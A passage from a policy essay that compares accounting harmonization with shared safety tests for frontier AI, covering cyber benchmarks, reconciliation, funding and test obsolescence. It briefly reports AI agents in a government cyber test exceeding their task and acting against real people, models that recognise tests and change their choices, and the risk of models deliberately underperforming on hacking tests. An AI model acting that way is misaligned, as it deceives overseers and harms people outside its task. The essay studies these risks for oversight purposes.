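Britain may also delay its own legislation. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. If the talks take years, Britain could go that long without a law to put the compact it proposed into effect.

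### Who has a text, and who has force?

The table compares the candidates on features that mattered in accounting: a legal duty with a set date, outside enforcement, and funding independent of the companies. The entries for bodies and laws that do not exist yet describe what they could do.

| Candidate | Layers it could unify | Legal duty and date | Enforcement | Funding | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
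| Frontier Model Forum | Vocabulary, some measurement | None | None | Member companies | Text |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Measurement, perhaps thresholds | None | Not yet defined | Mostly industry | Text |
| Executive Order 14409 | Measurement and a threshold, for cyberattacks only | None | Informal pressure | Government | Some force, but no public text |
| White House accord | Internal governance; standards may follow | No duty; voluntary dates in December and January | Auditors whom each company chooses | Companies | Outline of a text, political pressure |
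| Commerce Department's center | Measurement | None | None | Government | Text, if it publishes its methods |
| Act of Congress | All four | Possible | Possible | Government | Could supply both |
| ISO | Vocabulary, management procedures | None | Private certifiers | Members and sales | Text |
| European standards bodies | All four, within the limits of EU law | Duty exists; no date for a frontier standard | European Commission | Members, the EU and experts' employers | Could supply both in Europe |
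| Joint testing by institutes | Measurement | None | None | Governments | Tested methods |
| Manchester Compact | Vocabulary and principles | None | None | Governments | Possibly a text |

No candidate yet has both a common standard for frontier models and the power to make companies follow it. Europe is closest because its law already requires developers to manage severe risks and gives standards a legal role, but it doesn't yet have the standard itself.

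In the United States, the parts needed for a common standard are spread across separate efforts. The Standards Authority could write detailed tests, the accord has brought six developers together, and the government has shown that it can shut a model down. But the authority's founders plan to work without government oversight, the accord lets each company set its own minimum, and the government's test is secret. The three companies at first wanted federal oversight of the new authority, which would have combined some of these parts.

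## Which lessons from accounting carry over to frontier AI?

Anyone who tries to combine these efforts will have to decide what to standardize first, who can reject a company's framework, and who pays for the work. Accounting regulators faced the same decisions, and six lessons from their experience may apply to AI. Most need some changes because AI models improve much faster than accounting practices change, and there is no common unit, like the dollar, for measuring dangerous abilities.

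### Unify measurement before thresholds

Accounting standards specify how to measure profit, but each lender decides how much profit a borrower needs. The measurement standard needs to come first, because a bank that requires a profit of $80 learns little from the reported figure if the borrower can choose between a method that gives $60 and one that gives $100.

AI thresholds have the same weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how OpenAI's model performed on three sets of hacking tasks. In one set, its success rate was 39% on the hard challenges and zero on the "elite" ones. It averaged 59% on another set, and on the third it solved 20 of 22 tasks (91%) at least once. If a rule required stronger safeguards above a 50% success rate, whether Astra needed them would depend on the choice of tasks and scoring method.

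A shared test also requires less of companies than a shared threshold. Small oil producers fought a common accounting method because it would have lowered their reported profits. A bad result on a shared test might embarrass an AI developer, but the company could still apply its own threshold. Governments can run shared tests without the developers' agreement. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with several others on the ExploitBench hacking test and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

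Starting with measurement risks delay, because experts could spend years improving a test while companies release models under weak rules. There is also still no suitable test for biology. Regulators should therefore start with cyberattacks, and companies should keep applying their own thresholds in the meantime. The first common rules would fix the token budget, software setup, number of attempts, safeguard settings and scoring. They would also set a date for choosing a minimum threshold, even if the test still had flaws by then.

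### Require reconciliation to a common measure

Until 2007, a foreign company listed in the United States could use its own country's accounting rules if it also showed its results under US GAAP. Similarly, an AI developer could keep its own tests and also publish its model's results on a shared test.

Suppose Northern and Southern each test a model on their own set of hacking tasks. Northern allows ten attempts at each task and reports a success rate of 40%. Southern allows one attempt and reports 25%. An outside tester then gives both models the same 20 tasks under equal conditions. The companies would have to publish the following:

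| | Northern | Southern |
|---|---|---|
| Success on its own tasks | 40% | 25% |
| Attempts at each of its own tasks | 10 | 1 |
| Success on the shared tasks | 6 of 20 (30%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| 95% confidence interval for the shared result | 12–54% | 23–68% |
| Conditions for the shared tasks | One attempt, with the same tools, token budget and safeguard settings | The same |

Northern's model looks better at hacking in the companies' own results, but Southern's looks better in the shared results. Twenty tasks are too few to be sure that Southern's model is better. If the two models were equally capable, a gap of at least three tasks would appear about 40% of the time. The same percentages on 200 tasks would be much stronger evidence.

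Each company should also explain why its two results differ. For example, Northern could repeat its own tasks with one attempt each. If its success rate fell from 40% to 15%, the extra attempts would have added 25 percentage points. Northern's 30% on the shared tasks would then suggest that its own tasks were harder. Southern's own tasks would seem harder too, unless it had used different tools or a smaller token budget on them.

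An accountant can check a profit figure by recalculating it from existing records, but a tester checking a model's result has to run the model again. The computing can be inexpensive. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median cost of a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168 on Zero Energy, the hardest practice network built by the UK's AISI. A dozen such runs would cost about $2,000, though staff and secure facilities would add much more.

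A more serious problem is that developers might train their models to do well or badly on the shared tasks. An outside tester should therefore keep the tasks private and replace some of them regularly. The tester would publish the method, the testing conditions and the confidence intervals for every model so that others could check the work.

### Let an authority refuse a framework

International accounting standards (IFRS) spread quickly once the European Union required companies to use them, but the SEC never required American companies to do so.

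California can punish developers for breaking their own frameworks, but it cannot reject a framework for being weak. Anterola and colleagues describe their proposed cyber minimum as verifiable now but not yet enforceable. Outsiders can already run the network test, but nobody can require every developer to hand over data on how well its safeguards work, or punish a developer whose claims are unsupported.

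An authority could misuse this power or use it to protect the companies. The SEC twice overruled private accounting boards to let companies keep their choice of method. In AI, a government could also punish a company it disliked by refusing its framework.

The law should therefore limit the grounds for refusal and require them to be published in advance. An authority could refuse a framework that left out the shared test, set a threshold weaker than the minimum, or gave no evidence that its safeguards worked. It could not refuse a framework for being stricter than the minimum. It would have to decide by a fixed date, give written reasons, and let the company correct the problem or appeal.

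The law would also have to specify what happens after a refusal. For example, the company might be allowed to keep selling its existing models but not to release a more capable one until it had fixed the framework.

The body with the power to stop a release need not write the tests itself. Sunder's *Standards for Corporate Financial Reporting* notes that the SEC delegates writing accounting standards to FASB but keeps an oversight role. AI experts could similarly write the tests without having the power to stop a release.

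### Give permitted alternatives an end date

In 1978 the SEC allowed two accounting methods for oil producers, and both are still in use. The European Union, by contrast, made only a temporary exception when it adopted IFRS, giving some companies two more years to comply.

A temporary exception with an end date expires if regulators deadlock. Without an end date, a deadlock leaves the existing rules in place, as happened in 2012, when no route to IFRS could get three votes from the SEC's commissioners and American companies had to keep using US GAAP.

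A regulator that sets a common minimum will probably need to allow some alternatives at first. OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on a model's abilities and Google DeepMind's depends on added harm, so one company would have to change more than the other to meet that minimum. The regulator could let each company use its own method for a year, as long as it also reports the result under the shared method.

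However, a company's alternative method may be better than the common test. The company should be able to keep using its method if it shows, for example, that the method finds dangerous abilities that the common test misses. The regulator should then add the method to the common test rather than renew the company's exception, which would leave every other developer with the weaker test.

Companies will prepare for the end date only if they expect the regulator to keep to it. The original rule should include the date, and any extension should require a new public decision with reasons.

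### Plan for changes after agreement

Even after FASB and the IASB agreed on a rule, their versions sometimes diverged again when one board improved its own. AI developers could diverge much faster because they revise their frameworks and tests so often.

But a duty to make every change together could be dangerous, because a company that discovers a new risk should not have to wait for its rivals before acting. AISI had to act quickly in August 2026, when it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. By October 1 it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

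These changes made the tests safer but may have made the results harder to compare. A model with less internet access may solve fewer tasks even if its abilities are the same.

When a test changes, testers should therefore run both versions on at least one model. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of attempts on the old version and 30% on the new one, and the next model succeeds in 45% on the new one. Readers can then see a rise of 15 points on the new version. If the first model had been run only on the old version, ability would seem to have fallen from 60% to 45%.

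The agreement could also let a company tighten its own rules immediately and tell the standard-setter afterward. To loosen them, the company would have to give notice and explain the change, and it could never go below the minimum.

### Fund the standard-setter independently

The IASB depends partly on voluntary contributions, which made the SEC doubt its independence. FASB has a stronger position because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to pay a fee that funds its work.

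The companies' planned Standards Authority would have the IASB's problem in a worse form, because most of its money might come from a few developers that can leave. With a compulsory levy, industry could fund the authority, but no company could threaten to withdraw.

For example, if the authority needed $100 million a year and the developers it covered had combined revenue of $100 billion, the levy would be 0.1% of revenue. A company with revenue of $40 billion would pay $40 million, and one with $1 billion would pay $1 million. Charging in proportion to revenue would partly answer the complaint from Cohere's chief executive that the largest American companies could use safety rules to shut out competitors. Small developers might still find the tests expensive, so the levy should also cover the cost of running them.

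A levy does not protect the authority from political pressure, because a legislature could threaten to cut the levy after an unwelcome test result. The SEC's chair similarly pressured the IFRS Foundation by threatening renewed reconciliation. Setting the budget for several years at a time would make such threats less immediate. Publishing the authority's methods and results would help outsiders notice political interference.

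### The case for competing standards

All six lessons assume that a common standard is worth having. *Why Not Allow the FASB and IASB Standards to Compete* (Sunder and Dye, 2001) sets out the arguments for and against letting American companies choose between the two boards' rules.

Supporters of competition argue that it would make efficient standards more likely, because companies could leave a board that wrote bad ones. It would also help protect the boards from interest groups and allow different standards for different kinds of company. Investors could also learn from a company's choice. If one standard makes it harder to hide losses, a company that chooses it may have few to hide.

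Opponents fear a "race to the bottom", in which boards weaken their rules to attract companies. They also point out that most users of company accounts cannot judge technical differences between standards. *In Search of a New Financial Order*, a *Chief Executive* article from FASB's side of the debate, adds that many observers expected a choice of standards to increase confusion and costs. FASB also usually works against competition between methods. Its most common reason for starting a project is to reduce differences in practice, according to Hu and Wu's *Rational Inattention and Social Value of Standardization*.

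Some arguments for competition between standards also apply to AI. Nobody knows which tests best predict real harm, and companies that use different tests can discover different problems. A developer that publishes results from an unusually hard test may also gain customers' trust.

But the benefit of several tests depends on how companies use them. Suppose there are three tests, and each misses a certain danger 30% of the time for unrelated reasons. If companies run all three on every model, the chance that all of them miss the danger is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. If each company chooses one test, that test still has a 30% chance of missing the danger, and a company that wants to release quickly has a reason to choose the test most likely to miss it.

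Competition between standards also depends on someone punishing bad choices. Investors can sell the shares of a company whose accounts they distrust, but the potential victims of a cyberattack cannot make an AI developer use a better test. A free choice between standards would therefore be riskier in AI than in accounting, though developers should be free to run additional tests.

### How quickly tests age

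A common test could also preserve a poor measure long after better ones exist. AISI's 2026 results show how quickly a test could become outdated. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete TLO. A later version also succeeded in three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*).

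AISI responded by building harder networks, including Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had stronger security than TLO and that its designers had not deliberately left any route open. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra then solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12, according to Constantin. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

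AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models extra access at the start, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do to a real company. They do show that a test that no model had solved can become useless for ranking the best models as soon as a new generation arrives. ExploitBench became outdated just as fast. It was good enough for the joint British and American comparison in July, but Astra had a perfect score by September.

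In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, the length would roughly double in the five months it took to build Zero Energy and grow almost sixfold in a year. ISO's five-year review cycle would be far too slow for such a test, and Ziosi and colleagues give a range of three to 12 years for the International Electrotechnical Commission.

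Models may also change their behavior because they suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI are weakening. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavior audits, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and that this affected a choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The audits did not measure hacking ability, but a model could also deliberately do badly on a hacking test.

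An easy test can still serve as a minimum. If every new model completes TLO, then every new model needs stronger safeguards under the minimum proposed by Anterola and colleagues, and the test doesn't have to rank them. Higher thresholds need harder tests. Deliberate failure is a more serious problem for a minimum than an easy test is, because it could make a capable model look safe.

Because tests become outdated, the best approach is to set a permanent procedure for choosing and replacing them. A law could require a common test and name the body that chooses it. That body would review the test every six months, or sooner if a model succeeded in more than half of its attempts. Since a good test network can take five months to build, work on the next one should begin before any model has beaten the current one. At each review, testers could also look for signs that models suspected they were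 being tested, and compare test results with the models' behavior in real use.

This schedule works only if designers can build harder tests in time, and Zero Energy suggests that they may not always do so. When no unsolved test is available, a regulator should not treat the lack of evidence as a sign that a model is safe. It could require the developer to assume that the model has reached the next threshold until better evidence shows otherwise. OpenAI took a similar approach in August when it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical.

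### Where the comparison with accounting is weak

About 10,000 companies filed reports with the SEC in 2012, but METR found only 12 AI developers with safety frameworks in 2025. For now, this small number probably makes harmonization easier overall, because a dozen companies should be able to agree on a test more easily than thousands. However, each developer also has more power to block an agreement, and the refusal of one leading developer could leave a large part of the risk outside the standard. The number of developers may grow. AISI found that models with freely downloadable weights had moved closer to the frontier in cyber ability than in 2025, when they were six to ten months behind, though it could not say whether they would match the most recent advances.

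Faster change makes it harder to agree on a detailed standard, since a particular test may be out of date before negotiations end. But it also makes it easier to persuade companies to replace their own tests, because they lose less by switching. An oil producer that changed its accounting method would have had to replace a system it could otherwise have used for decades, while an AI developer may need a new cyber test within months anyway.

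Accountants also have a settled unit of measurement. Two methods can give different profits, but both figures are in dollars, so a reader can see the size of the gap. An AI test score is meaningful only for a particular set of tasks, attempts and tools. AISI's measure of task length is a possible common unit, but it too depends on how many tokens a model may use and how reliably it must succeed. Expected harm in dollars would be more useful, but the estimates are still too uncertain to serve as a standard. The lack of a common unit makes harmonization harder, and it is the main reason to require a common test before anyone tries to convert old results.

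The people at risk are different too. Bad accounts mainly harm investors, who have a financial reason to demand better ones. A cyberattack or an engineered disease could harm people who have never bought anything from an AI company. Like the families downstream from the paper mill, they have no influence over what the company reports. Developers therefore face less pressure from the people they endanger, which makes voluntary harmonization harder in AI and strengthens the case for a legal duty. A serious incident could make such a duty much easier to pass into law.

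### Could a minimum make the strictest companies worse?

A common minimum can become a ceiling if companies with stricter rules decide that meeting it is enough. Without a minimum, companies may copy the weakest framework.

Northern, Southern and a third company, Eastern, have equally capable models, each of which succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. Northern makes ten attempts, Eastern makes five and Southern makes one. A regulator then introduces a minimum of five attempts.

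| | Northern detects the danger | Eastern detects the danger | Southern detects the danger | All three detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 65% | 41% | 10% | 3% |
| Minimum of five, and Northern keeps ten | 65% | 41% | 41% | 11% |
| Minimum of five, and Northern cuts to five | 41% | 41% | 41% | 7% |

If a single undetected model could cause serious harm, the last column matters most. In that case, the minimum improves safety even if no company does more than it requires, because it strengthens the weakest company's testing more than it weakens the strictest company's.

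The result changes if Northern is far ahead and has the only dangerous model. Its chance of detecting the danger falls from 65% to 41%, and better testing at Southern does not offset the drop. The risk of a ceiling is therefore greatest when the strictest company is also the most advanced.

The race to the weakest framework currently seems the greater risk. Several developers have models of similar ability, and the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all let a rival's weak safeguards affect what the company does. Anterola and colleagues argue that a minimum would reduce this pressure, because each company could be more confident that its competitors had to take comparable precautions. There is no equivalent evidence yet on whether a minimum would become a ceiling, because companies have no common minimum to fall back to.

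A regulator can still make the legal minimum less likely to become a ceiling. Publishing each company's full test results would let a stricter developer show customers that it does more than the law requires. The regulator could also raise the minimum once most companies exceed it, because waiting for all of them would let the company with the weakest framework decide when the standard improved.
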